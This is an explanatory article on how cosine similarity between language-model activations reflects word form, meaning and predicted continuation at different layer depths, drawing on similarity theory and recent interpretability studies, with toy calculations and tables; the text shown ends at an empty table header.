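# What similar activations have in common: how layer depth and surrounding context change the answer

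## What it means for two activations to be alike in some respect

A language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to fill a gap in a text or come next. The program turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and changes that list many times before producing its output. Researchers compare these lists to learn what information the model holds about a text at each stage. Two places in a text can have similar lists because they contain the same word, because their words mean nearly the same thing, or because the model predicts the same next word. According to a common account, similarity reflects word form early in the network, meaning in the middle, and the predicted next word at the end. Testing this account requires care about what a similarity score measures.

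### From text to vectors

Before a model processes a text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually one token, while rarer words are split into several. The model stores one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, so "bank" starts from the same vector in every sentence, though some models add information about its position.

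The vector a model computes for a word can depend on the sentence around it, so researchers call each appearance of a word in a particular text an occurrence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives the example of "dog" in two sentences, one about a panda dog running on a road and the other about a dog with bacon on his back. If a model gave both occurrences the same vector, the surrounding words would have had no influence. Any difference between the vectors comes from the context.

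Each layer brings context into the vector at a token position. It combines the vector with information from other positions, computes a correction and adds the correction to the vector. The vector is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, and whatever an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it or larger additions outweigh it. An activation, or hidden state, is the value of this sum at one token position after one layer. A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model gives 320 activations, plus the ten input vectors, which count as layer 0.

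Models differ in how many layers they have, so relative depth is more useful than layer number for comparing them. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers, and it runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) uses eight openly available models with 28 to 42 layers and activations of 3,072 to 5,120 numbers each. Layer 12 is less than a third of the way through the deepest of these models, but it is the last layer of the version of GPT-2 that Ethayarajh used.

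It also matters which positions can influence an activation. In a left-to-right model, such as GPT-2 and the models behind most chat assistants, the activation at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a next-token prediction, a probability for every token that might follow. In a masked model, such as BERT, the activation at each position can depend on the whole sentence. The model learns during training to restore tokens that have been hidden.

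In a left-to-right model, the activations at "bank" are identical in every layer for "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", because the two texts are the same up to and including that word. This holds even though the first bank is a slope and the second a business. The model can distinguish the two senses only at later positions, whereas a masked model can distinguish them at "bank" itself because it also uses the words that follow. Similarly, "expected continuation" is a natural property of activations in a left-to-right model, but its nearest counterpart in a masked model is the token that the model would restore at that position.

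Researchers often compare words or passages longer than one token, which requires turning several activations into one vector. This step is called pooling, and the usual choices are to average the activations or to take the one at the last token. In a left-to-right model, only the last position depends on the whole text, but the model also computes what comes next there, so the choice affects what the vector represents. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over the pieces of a word, and in one set-up they averaged again over 50 sentences containing it. The second average gives a stable vector for the word in general, but it also mixes whatever senses the word had in those sentences.

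With one vector per item, the usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Doubling every number in one vector doubles both that sum and the vector's length, so the similarity stays the same.

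### Why the score names no respect

A cosine of 0.96 is a single number and doesn't show which property the two items share. Philosophers and psychologists noticed this problem with similarity in general long before anyone computed an activation.

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that if similarity is the number of properties two things share, and any class of things counts as a property, then everything is equally similar to everything else. In a universe of three things, any two share exactly two classes: the one containing only them and the one containing all three. In a universe of n things, every pair shares 2 to the power n − 2 classes. Counting only the important properties avoids this result, but importance depends on the purpose. At an airport check-in desk, a spectator compares bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination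 and owner. So the phrase "is similar to" is, in Goodman's words, "little more than a blank to be filled". A claim of similarity must specify a respect, the property in which the two things are alike.

He also complained that filling the blank makes the word "similar" superfluous, since to call two things similar in colour is only to say that they have the same colour. This is a problem for a philosopher who hopes to explain properties through similarity, but it helps an experimenter, who can establish each respect without looking at any activation. Two positions share a word form if the same token stands there. They share a meaning if a dictionary or a panel of readers assigns them the same sense. They share an expected continuation if the model's probabilities for the next token agree. The experimenter must still make some decisions, such as whether "Bank" and "bank" count as one form (many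 vocabularies list them as separate tokens), but can make them in advance and then check whether cosine similarity tracks each respect.

Goodman's argument applies only partly to cosine similarity. A cosine depends on the numbers in the two vectors, not on every conceivable property. Those numbers fix how much each difference contributes, so anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) considers a position of this kind for human perception: if the senses weighted properties in a fixed way, Goodman would be technically right, but psychologists could go on using "similarity" as shorthand for similarity under those weights. The paper rejects this position for people because their judgments are too flexible. The position fits a trained model with a fixed text much better, though nobody has labelled each direction in the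 vector to show whether it carries spelling, sense or prediction.

Medin and colleagues also objected that Goodman's analysis leaves out how properties combine. Most judgments of similarity draw on several properties at once, and the rule that merges them into one verdict does some of the explanatory work. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, had proposed such a rule:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

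Here A and B are the sets of features of items a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is. The constants θ, α and β weight the features that both items have, those that only a has, and those that only b has, respectively. When α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. Tversky found this asymmetry in people's judgments: they rated North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Cosine similarity cannot reproduce it, because swapping a and b does not change the cosine.

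In Tversky's theory, a feature's prominence depends on the other items under consideration. To test this, he asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden, 36% Hungary and 15% Poland. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden, 60% Hungary and 26% Norway, so Sweden fell from first place to last. Medin and colleagues explained the shift by how people group the countries. Beside Poland and Hungary, which were then both communist, Austria and Sweden stand out as democracies. With Norway on the list, geography stands out instead, and Austria is grouped with Hungary. The shift was unusually large for Austria; the average over all 20 pairs of lists was 9 percentage points.

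Part of the effect may occur because Norway resembles Sweden and takes votes from it. If we combine the votes for similar countries, Sweden's 49% on the first list compares with 40% for Sweden and Norway on the second, leaving nine points of Sweden's 35-point drop. Similarly, Hungary's 60% on the second list compares with 51% for Hungary and Poland on the first. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this in a replication with a preregistered analysis and larger samples of Dutch students and American online workers. People's choices shifted again, though less than in 1977. When participants instead ranked all the options, which removes vote splitting, the pooled effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although one of the four studies still showed a clear effect. Tversky's figures are therefore good evidence that the country people choose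 as most similar depends on the list, but weak evidence that the list changes how alike Austria and Sweden seem.

An experiment by Medin and colleagues is a better test of that stronger claim because it used ratings, and rating one pair higher doesn't require rating another lower. Students rated the similarity of pairs of words from 1 to 9, sometimes seeing one pair at a time and sometimes two. Sunrise and sunset scored 4.6 when seen separately, and sunrise and sunbeam scored 5.2. The same pairs scored 6.4 and 5.7 when seen together, so the order reversed. Across eight such sets, each with a pair of opposites and a pair from one category, the opposites averaged 4.5 and the category pairs 5.0 when seen separately, compared with 5.5 and 5.3 when seen together. The averages are close, and only two of the eight sets reversed individually, but the opposites gained more than the category pairs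 in seven of the eight. Medin and colleagues suggest that a pair of opposites on its own draws attention to the one dimension on which the words differ, and that adding a third word makes what they share noticeable again. The comparison therefore helps determine the respect in which two words are judged alike.

Unlike a person's similarity rating, the cosine between two activations does not change when a third item is brought in for comparison, because the activations are fixed once the model has processed the two texts. Other items can only change how that cosine ranks. The text around a word, however, changes the activation itself, before any comparison takes place. An experimenter who wants to imitate the separate ratings of sunrise and sunset should therefore give the model each word in its own text. If all the words are in one prompt, the earlier ones influence the later ones, and the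 result is closer to the joint ratings.

### A working definition and two ways to test it

At a given layer and in given contexts, similarity between activations tracks a property if pairs that share the property have higher similarity scores than pairs that don't, with other properties held fixed.

The last condition matters most because a high score can have several causes. Suppose that pairs of occurrences of "bank" in the financial sense score higher than random pairs. They share a meaning, but also a token, a part of speech, and probably much of the vocabulary around them. Any of these could produce the high score. The definition also allows similarity at one layer to track several respects at once. If it tracks both form and meaning, the interesting question is which has the larger effect.

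A matched triple tests which of two properties makes activations more similar. It consists of an anchor, an item that shares only property A with the anchor, and an item that shares only property B. To compare form with meaning, an experimenter could use "bank" in a sentence about a river as the anchor. The same-form item could be "bank" in a sentence about loans, which has a different meaning, and the same-meaning item could be "shore" in a sentence about a river, which has a different form but nearly the same meaning. The experimenter computes the cosine similarity between the anchor's activation and each of the other two, and notes which is higher. Over many triples, the share in which the same-form item is closer indicates which property affects similarity more at that layer. A share near 50% means that neither does so consistently.

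The arrangement resembles an example that Tversky borrowed from William James. Jamaica is like Cuba in location, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Cuba corresponds to the anchor, and Jamaica and Russia correspond to neighbours that resemble it in different respects.

The sentences in a triple should match in length, in the position of the word, and in how many of the anchor's words they repeat. If the sentence with "shore" repeats more of them than the sentence with "loans" does, the test measures shared surroundings. A triple also ranks only the two properties it was built to compare. If the item that shares the anchor's form scores higher, shared meaning may still raise the other item's score above that of an unrelated item. Adding a fourth item that shares neither property would test this. If the item that shares the anchor's meaning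 scores higher, some third property may still matter more than both.

To compute the neighbour count, the experimenter takes each item in a collection, ranks all the others by their cosine with it, and records what share of the nearest ten, say, have the same property as the item. This share has to be compared with chance. If 5% of the collection consists of occurrences of "bank", chance alone would put about half an occurrence, on average, among the ten nearest neighbours of a "bank", so finding eight would be remarkable. Schiekiera and colleagues report a similarly named measure of how far a word's nearest neighbours in the activations coincide with its nearest neighbours according to the model's own answers in a word-association task. Their measure compares two overall patterns of similarity rather than testing for a single property.

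A neighbour count depends on the collection being searched. In a collection with many repeated words and no synonyms, the nearest neighbours will tend to share form, because nothing in it could be close by meaning alone. If each word occurs only once, no neighbour can share the form. Published proportions from different collections are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model and layer.

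### A toy calculation

An invented example shows how similarities in several respects combine into a single cosine similarity. Its weights are chosen to fit the common account of early, middle and late layers, not measured from a model.

Let every activation be the sum of three parts, one for word form, one for meaning and one for the predicted next token. Each part lies in its own set of directions, perpendicular to the directions of the other two. Write f, m and p for vectors of length 1 in these sets, and F, M and P for the squared weights, so that an activation is

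x = √F f + √M m + √P p

A second activation y at the same layer has the same weights but its own vectors f′, m′ and p′. In the product x · y, every term that mixes two kinds of part, such as f · m′, is zero, because the parts are perpendicular. What remains is

x · y = F (f · f′) + M (m · m′) + P (p · p′)

Both x and y have a squared length of F + M + P, so dividing by the two lengths means dividing by that sum. Since f and f′ have length 1, f · f′ is already the cosine between the two form parts, and the same goes for the others. With s for the similarity of each part:

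cos(x, y) = (F s_form + M s_meaning + P s_prediction) / (F + M + P)

The cosine between two activations is therefore the average of the similarities of their parts, weighted by the square of each part's weight. As an example, we can suppose that the squared weights for form, meaning and prediction are 8, 1 and 1 at an early layer, 2, 6 and 2 at a middle layer, and 1, 2 and 7 at a late layer, so that they add up to 10 at each layer. The similarity of a part is 1 if the pair shares that property completely, and we assume it is 0 if the pair does not share it.

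| What the pair shares | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Meaning only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Prediction only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Form and prediction | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Form and meaning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The row for form and prediction is the awkward one because its late-layer score can be high without any shared meaning. "We fished from the bank" and "We borrowed from the bank" end in the same word in different senses, and a full stop or an "and" could well follow either. Suppose that the predictions agree completely. The toy cosine at the late layer is then 0.8, and anyone who took a high score as a sign of shared meaning would be wrong about this pair. The pair's score falls to 0.4 at the middle layer before rising again, so the change across layers gives information that no single score does.

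In a triple that compares form with meaning, form outweighs meaning at the early layer (0.8 to 0.1) and meaning outweighs form at the middle layer (0.6 to 0.2), as expected. Meaning also outweighs form at the late layer (0.2 to 0.1), but prediction outweighs both combined. An experimenter who ran only this triple might miss this and report that late layers group words by meaning.

The example also shows how cosine similarity differs from probing, another common tool. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. The premise, as Ethayarajh describes it, is that if a simple linear model can predict the property accurately, the activations must encode it. At the toy early layer, a probe for meaning could succeed every time because it can learn to use the meaning directions and ignore the rest, even though meaning accounts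 for a tenth of the cosine. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations encode a property, but whether that property makes two activations similar depends on its weight.

In real activations, the experimenter cannot observe the three parts separately, and the parts need not be perpendicular. Meaning and prediction are especially hard to separate, since what a word means affects what is likely to follow it.

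### The random-pair baseline

In the toy example, two activations with nothing in common score 0. In real models, even unrelated activations usually score above 0, and in some layers far above it, because the activations at a layer tend to share a component whatever the text. Ethayarajh, who measured this in GPT-2 and BERT, gave a hypothetical example of why it matters. Suppose occurrences of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, this would mean that the sentence hardly affects the word's activation. But if two randomly chosen words average 0.99 at that layer, occurrences of the same word are less alike than random words, so the context has changed them a great deal.

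The random-pair baseline is the average cosine between randomly chosen activations at a layer. It differs from layer to layer, so Ethayarajh estimated it for each layer from 1,000 randomly sampled word activations and subtracted it from the raw score.

A high baseline compresses the similarity scale. We can see this by adding a fourth part to the toy activations that is the same in all of them and perpendicular to the other three. If its squared weight is 90, the total becomes 100, and a random pair scores 90/100, or 0.90. At the early layer, a pair that shares only form now scores 0.98, and a pair that shares only meaning scores 0.91. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither do the results from triples and neighbour counts, which depend only on order. But the range from "nothing in common" to "identical" now runs only from 0.90 to 1. Subtracting the baseline of 0.90 leaves 0.08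 and 0.01, and dividing these by the remaining range of 0.10 restores the original 0.8 and 0.1.

Before computing cosines, Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted from each activation the average over their whole vocabulary at that layer, to remove the common component. In the toy case, this removes the constant part and restores the first table if the other parts average to zero. In real activations, other directions may still dominate the cosine after this correction.

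Pooling also changes the baseline. If we average 50 toy activations that share only the constant part, that part keeps its squared weight of 90, while the other parts largely cancel and their squared weight falls from 10 to about 10/50, or 0.2. Two such averages from unrelated texts then have a cosine of about 90/90.2, or 0.998. In this example, a cosine of 0.98 is well above the baseline for single tokens but below the baseline for averages, so the random pairs must be pooled in the same way as the pairs under study.

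## Shared word form: what early layers group together and how long wording keeps counting

So far, "word form" has meant the identity of the written token. Researchers also use "lexical" for looser kinds of similarity, such as two words that share a piece or two sentences that share much of their vocabulary. Items can be similar in one of these ways but not the others, so evidence about one kind may not apply to another.

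### Kinds of lexical likeness

| Kind of likeness | A pair that has it | What the pair lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same token | "saw" in "I saw her" and in "a rusty saw" | The dictionary word and the part of speech differ |
| Shared word piece | "poor" as "po" + "or", and "error" as "err" + "or" | The words and their parts of speech differ |
| Same dictionary word | "go" and "went" | No token or piece in common |
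| Same part of speech | "river" and "loan" | No token, piece or dictionary word in common |
| Overlapping words | "they swim now" and "now they swim" | The last tokens, "now" and "swim", have nothing in common |

The example of "poor" and "error" comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026). Busigin and Pinter split each word into two pieces before giving it to a model, although the model's vocabulary contains both words whole.

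A dictionary word is easier to separate from its inflection, the change of form that marks a plural or a past tense, than from its part of speech, because forms of the same word, such as "go" and "went", normally share a part of speech. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, give the example of "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped". "Walked" shares a dictionary word with "walk" and an inflection with "jumped", so we can ask which it is closer to.

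A model doesn't receive letters, so words that look alike to a reader, such as "walk" and "walked", don't necessarily have similar input vectors. If the vocabulary contains both words whole, each has its own vector, and any similarity between the vectors is learned in training. If the tokenizer splits "walked" into "walk" and "ed", the two words share a piece, but an experimenter who takes the activation at the last piece is comparing "walk" with "ed".

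Word overlap is a property of whole texts, so its effect on the similarity score depends on how we pool the token vectors. If we average the input vectors, "they swim now" and "now they swim" get identical results, but if we use only the last token of each, we compare "now" with "swim".

### Why the first layers favour form

Because every occurrence of "bank" starts from the same input vector, any two have a cosine of 1 at layer 0, apart from any effect of position. After n layers, the activation is the running sum

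x = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where e is the input vector and the u's are the corrections that the layers add. Suppose that e has length 1, that the corrections add up to a vector of squared length k, and that this vector is perpendicular to e and unrelated between the two occurrences. Their cosine is then 1/(1 + k). It is 0.5 when the corrections have added as much as the input vector contributed (k = 1), and 0.1 when k is 9. Similarity between occurrences of the same token thus starts at its maximum and falls as the layers add other things. This follows from the design of the network, whatever the model has learned. How fast it falls is a matter for experiment, because real corrections can also reinforce the input vector or cancel part of it.

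Even so, the input vectors carry some information about grammar and meaning. Li and Subramani trained probes to read a word's inflection from the activations of 25 models, 19 of which they tested on English. At the start of the network, the English probes were right for about 90 to 94% of words. The input vectors also supported analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". These worked better for whole words than for words represented by the average of their pieces. Two different tokens can therefore be similar at layer 0 because of their grammar or meaning, although no pair can be more similar than two copies of the same token.

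### From word pieces to words

A word that the tokenizer splits has no vector of its own at the input, so the model has to assemble one. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, and looks for the process in a model's weights without running any text through it.

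In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested at which layers a model's activations distinguish whole words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, receives in two to four pieces. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces between words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then classified each item as a word or nonword using the four nearest neighbours of the activation at its last piece. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13. At the next-to-last piece, where the word was still incomplete, it reached only 61%. The activations therefore reflected complete words, and not just pieces that often occur together.

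In another experiment, they split words that the model normally receives whole, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the activation at the last piece with every input vector in the vocabulary. From layer 8 onwards, the closest vector was often the one for the original word, "cats", rather than the one for "ts". This was true of more than 80% of words at layer 15, almost halfway through the network, and of fewer words after that. When a typing error caused the split, the share peaked at about 40%.

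A layer has two parts, and both help join the pieces of a word. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network then computes a further correction from the activation at one position alone. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last piece of a two-piece word drew heavily on the piece before it in the first two or three layers, after which the attention weight fell by up to 90%. When they deleted the feedforward corrections that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the model recovered 18% of the words instead of 85%. Deleting the same number of corrections at random made little difference.

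Busigin and Pinter measured how well Llama 2 7B joins the pieces of a split word by taking the cosine similarity between the last piece and the same word given whole, at the next-to-last layer. "Folder" split after "fo" scored 0.94, but "food" split at the same place scored 0.51. "Poor" as "po" + "or" scored 0.91, and "error" as "err" + "or" scored 0.48. They then copied parts of the computation for a word that was joined successfully into the run for a word that wasn't, where both words ended in the same piece. In the first layer, this had no effect at the last position, which still represented only the piece itself. In the second layer, copying only the attention output closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. Across twelve models, the joining happened mostly in the first 6 to 30% of the layers. It took one to five layers in models whose attention uses the distance between tokens,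 and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text.

A shared piece therefore usually makes activations similar for only a few layers. "Po" + "or" and "err" + "or" start with identical vectors at their last position, but within a few layers the vector for "po" + "or" resembles the one for "poor". When the model fails to join the pieces, the last piece can keep affecting the output. After "advance" + "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. Busigin and Pinter could test only artificial splits, because they needed the whole word for comparison. Kaplan and colleagues tested words that the tokenizer does split, by inserting the activation into a prompt for the model to repeat the word. The model succeeded for 64% of words with activations from the best layers, but for nearly 23% it failed whichever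 layer the activation came from.

Early layers that combine pieces in this way still produce a word form. An activation at "ts" that resembles the one for "cats" now represents the whole word instead of the piece, but it isn't necessarily any closer to the one for "kittens".

### How much of the word stays readable

If later layers discarded word form, a probe should be unable to recover it there. Li and Subramani trained linear probes at every layer to identify the dictionary form of each word in a sentence. The table gives the probes' accuracy for English at five relative depths.

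| Model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 86% | 77% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-2 XL | 91% | 83% | 74% | 69% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94% | 82% | 69% | 79% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 88% | 76% | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 95% | 77% | 81% | 78% |

In BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), the probes' accuracy for the dictionary word fell steadily with depth. In the three newer models it dipped at half depth, recovered a little, and fell again towards the end. Accuracy for inflection stayed above 90% at nearly every depth in all five models, with one reading just under. The difference may be partly because the dictionary word is harder to identify, since there are far more dictionary words than inflections to choose from and the probes made most of their errors on rare words. In Turkish, whose words take many different endings, accuracy for the dictionary word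 fell from 95% to 25%.

As a control, Li and Subramani gave every written form an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. The probes for dictionary words did only slightly better than these control probes, so they had mostly learned to recognise individual written forms, not what "walk" and "walked" have in common. This weakens the results as evidence about dictionary words but makes the control useful as a measure of form. For Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the reported advantage gives a control accuracy of about 91% at the input, 56% at half depth, 63% at three quarters and 60% at the end. Written form therefore becomes harder to read in the middle layers and then partly recovers.

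*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for exact tokens in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts. The paper's probe applies a learned linear map to an activation and picks the token whose input vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The probe worked best in the earliest layers and worst around mid-depth, then partly recovered before declining again near the end, where the training objective has more influence on the activations.

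This seems to conflict with the experiment on "cats", in which the match with the original word was best near the middle, partly because the two tests count different outputs as correct. At the position of "ts", the correct output for the token probe is "ts", whereas Kaplan and colleagues counted "cats". A model that replaces the piece with the whole word therefore scores worse on the token probe and better on their test. This difference in scoring can't explain the whole dip, since many tokens are already whole words. The experiments also used different models.

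As in the toy example, a probe can read information that has little effect on the cosine. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a few of the numbers in an activation reach about 8,000, and one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variation between activations. These directions can dominate a cosine, but Li and Subramani still read inflection from that model at half depth with 96% accuracy.

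Early-layer activations also reflect part of speech, but detecting this requires vector length as well as cosine. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) compares function words, such as "the" and "of", with content words, such as nouns and verbs. For each token in a text, it tests whether the token's cosines with the other tokens predict the lengths of their vectors. It calls a token a repelling magnet if the vectors that point in a similar direction tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In 100 paragraphs of about 200 words each, the repelling magnets in the early layers were mostly function words. The correlation between word type and a magnet's strength and sign was as high as 0.8, and it declined with depth in all five models (BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2).

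In the left-to-right models, a token's activation can't depend on later words, so Liu and colleagues gave the models each paragraph twice and measured activations in the second copy. To test whether BERT needs these vectors, they also set the repelling magnets in its first layer to zero. A version trained to label parts of speech then labeled 7% of tokens correctly, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of vectors at random. A version trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative was right 61% of the time, compared with 78% after random removal.

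The study shows that early layers distinguish the two classes of words, but it doesn't show that function words have high cosine similarity with each other. Function words are also few and very frequent, so the correlation could partly reflect how the model handles common tokens.

### When wording competes with meaning

The most direct test of whether wording still affects similarity in later layers uses matched triples. Rizwan and colleagues matched each anchor with a paraphrase and a distractor that repeats many of the anchor's words but has a different meaning. One set of 125,000 triples came from CounterFact, a collection of prompts about facts. For the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from".

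The other set had 4,752 items and came from SugarCrepe++, a collection of image captions that Rizwan and colleagues used without the images. Its distractors replace or swap an object or an attribute, or replace a relation. In one item, the anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", the paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", and the distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake".

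For an anchor a, a paraphrase p and a distractor q, the success rate at a layer is

success rate = (number of triples with d(a, p) < min{d(a, q), d(p, q)}) / (number of triples)

Here d is the distance between two vectors after scaling both to length 1. Since d² = 2 − 2 cos, a smaller distance means a higher cosine. A triple succeeds when the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest of its three pairs. If the order of the distances were random, a third of the triples would succeed, compared with half in a test with two comparisons.

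Some of these triples can't be passed at the input. The anchor and the distractor about the spoon and the cupcake contain exactly the same words, so the averages of their input vectors are identical and the distance between them is 0. The paraphrase has different words, so it must be further from the anchor. Word order can affect these distances only in later layers.

Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 after ordinary pretraining and again after further training to follow instructions. Throughout the network, distractors still had activations closer to the original sentence's than paraphrases did, though less often in later layers. The two versions of each model behaved alike until about the middle layers, then the instruction-trained version improved faster. Even so, failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common in the upper layers.

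Averaged activations generally did better than last-token activations, most clearly on CounterFact. According to the paper, this is because a single position doesn't take in enough of the sentence. The Justin Fleming example may also have a simpler explanation. The anchor and the distractor both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to", so the last-token comparison starts with a perfect match for the wrong pair. The last-token results also depended more on the wording of the instruction before each text, especially in the second half of the network.

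The team also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. They were almost perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. Training for meaning therefore reduces the influence of wording but does not remove it.

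These triples don't completely isolate wording. "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" and the same caption with "closed" in place of "open" describe nearly the same scene, so a high cosine between them partly reflects shared meaning. The distractors also tend to keep the anchor's sentence structure, while the paraphrases often change it. A failure shows that the activations give the one changed detail too little weight relative to everything else the sentences share, but shared tokens may not be the only cause.

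With averaged activations, the success rate often dipped in the middle of the network before recovering. Rizwan and colleagues place the dip at 40 to 60% of the depth, where their token probe also performed worst. They found a similar dip in scores on a standard text-embedding benchmark, in tasks such as classification, retrieval and rating how similar two sentences are. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that middle layers are best for meaning. The exceptions were reranking, where scores barely changed with depth, and clustering, where they tended to rise, though unevenly. In a further test on Gemma 3, probes for word sense also did worse at mid-depth than in early layers, then partly recovered.

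Compression may explain the dip. In most of the models, the activations for a text's tokens varied along fewer directions in the middle layers and spread out again later. But the KaLM model showed a similar dip even though this spread hardly changed with depth, so compression can't be the full explanation. Whatever its cause, the dip is a problem for any account in which meaning matters more as form matters less, because both are weak in these layers.

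Shared wording also affects tools built on activations. BERTScore, which automatically measures summary quality, matches each token in one text with the token in the other whose activation has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Rizwan and colleagues took 500 news articles with summaries and had a language model write a distractor for each article that reused its words without conveying anything it said. BERTScore, using activations from 40 layers into its model, rated the distractor at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to a text rather than comparing activations, did so in 20%. The test is deliberately extreme, because the language model was told to use as many of the article's words as possible, but it shows that shared wording can outweigh meaning many layers above the input.

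Shared wording had a smaller effect in an experiment that edited facts in a model's weights. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the most likely next token had changed for 57% of prompts that asked about other facts in the wording of an edit, and for 49% of prompts that asked about those same facts in different words.

Form can still decide a close comparison in later layers, even though the common account is right that its share is largest at the input and that early layers turn pieces into words. In the toy model's late layer, the squared weights for form, meaning and prediction were 1, 2 and 7, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 of the total. Suppose an anchor, its paraphrase and a distractor all lead to the same prediction, so that only form and meaning can separate them. The paraphrase has a similarity to the anchor of 0.3 in form and 0.9 in meaning, and the distractor, which changes one detail, has 0.9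 in form and 0.8 in meaning. Form and meaning then add 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.21 to the paraphrase's cosine and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.25 to the distractor's, so the distractor is closer to the anchor even though form has the smallest weight. If the distractor were about a different person and its similarity in meaning were only 0.2, form and meaning would add 0.13 to its cosine, and the paraphrase would be closer. A model can therefore do well on CounterFact and poorly on SugarCrepe++ at the same layer, with the same weight on form.

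## Shared meaning: word sense, sentence meaning and the middle layers

Middle layers are usually said to group items by meaning, but two items can share meaning in several ways. Two occurrences of a word can have the same sense, two texts can be about the same topic, and two sentences can say the same thing, in one language or in two. Items can share one of these properties without sharing the others, and experiments don't always find them in the same layers.

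### Kinds of shared meaning

The table compares five sentences with "The bank raised its interest rates".

| Sentence | Contains a word with the sense of "bank" | Same topic | Same sentence meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank cut its interest rates" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The bank sponsors our football team" | Yes | No | No |
| "Mortgages will soon cost more" | No | Yes | No |
| "The lender put up its interest rates" | Nearly | Yes | Nearly |
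| "La banque a relevé ses taux d'intérêt" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sentence about cutting rates differs in meaning from the original but shares its topic and almost all of its word forms and word senses, so a score that tracks any of these would place the two very close together. The French translation has the same meaning as the original but hardly any of the same tokens. Translation is therefore a stricter test of shared meaning than English paraphrase, which usually reuses some of the original's words. Sentences can share a meaning even when their individual words don't, as with "he kicked the bucket" and "he died".

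Experimenters can study a word's sense by comparing the activations at that word, but a sentence's meaning depends on all its words, so they have to pool activations across the sentence. The claim that middle layers track meaning could therefore be true of pooled sentence vectors and false of the activations at single words, even within one model.

### Word sense

Zhu Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, looked for word sense in Llama 2, a left-to-right model with 32 layers. They used Word-in-Context, a benchmark in which the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. Guessing gets 50% right and people get 80%. The team computed the cosine similarity between the word's two activations and answered "same" if it exceeded a cut-off. They chose the cut-off for each layer on 638 examples and measured accuracy on 1,400 others.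 Both contexts contain the same word, so its form can't reveal the answer. The method also directly tests what makes activations alike, because it uses cosine similarity.

In "the bank of the river", a left-to-right model can't use the later word "river" at the position of "bank". To get around this, Zhu Liu and colleagues gave the model the text twice and took the activation at the word in the second copy, after the model had processed the whole text once. They also used a prompt that quotes the text, asks what the word means "in one word" and ends in a colon, and took the activation at the colon.

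| Model and input | Activation taken at | Best layer | Relative depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
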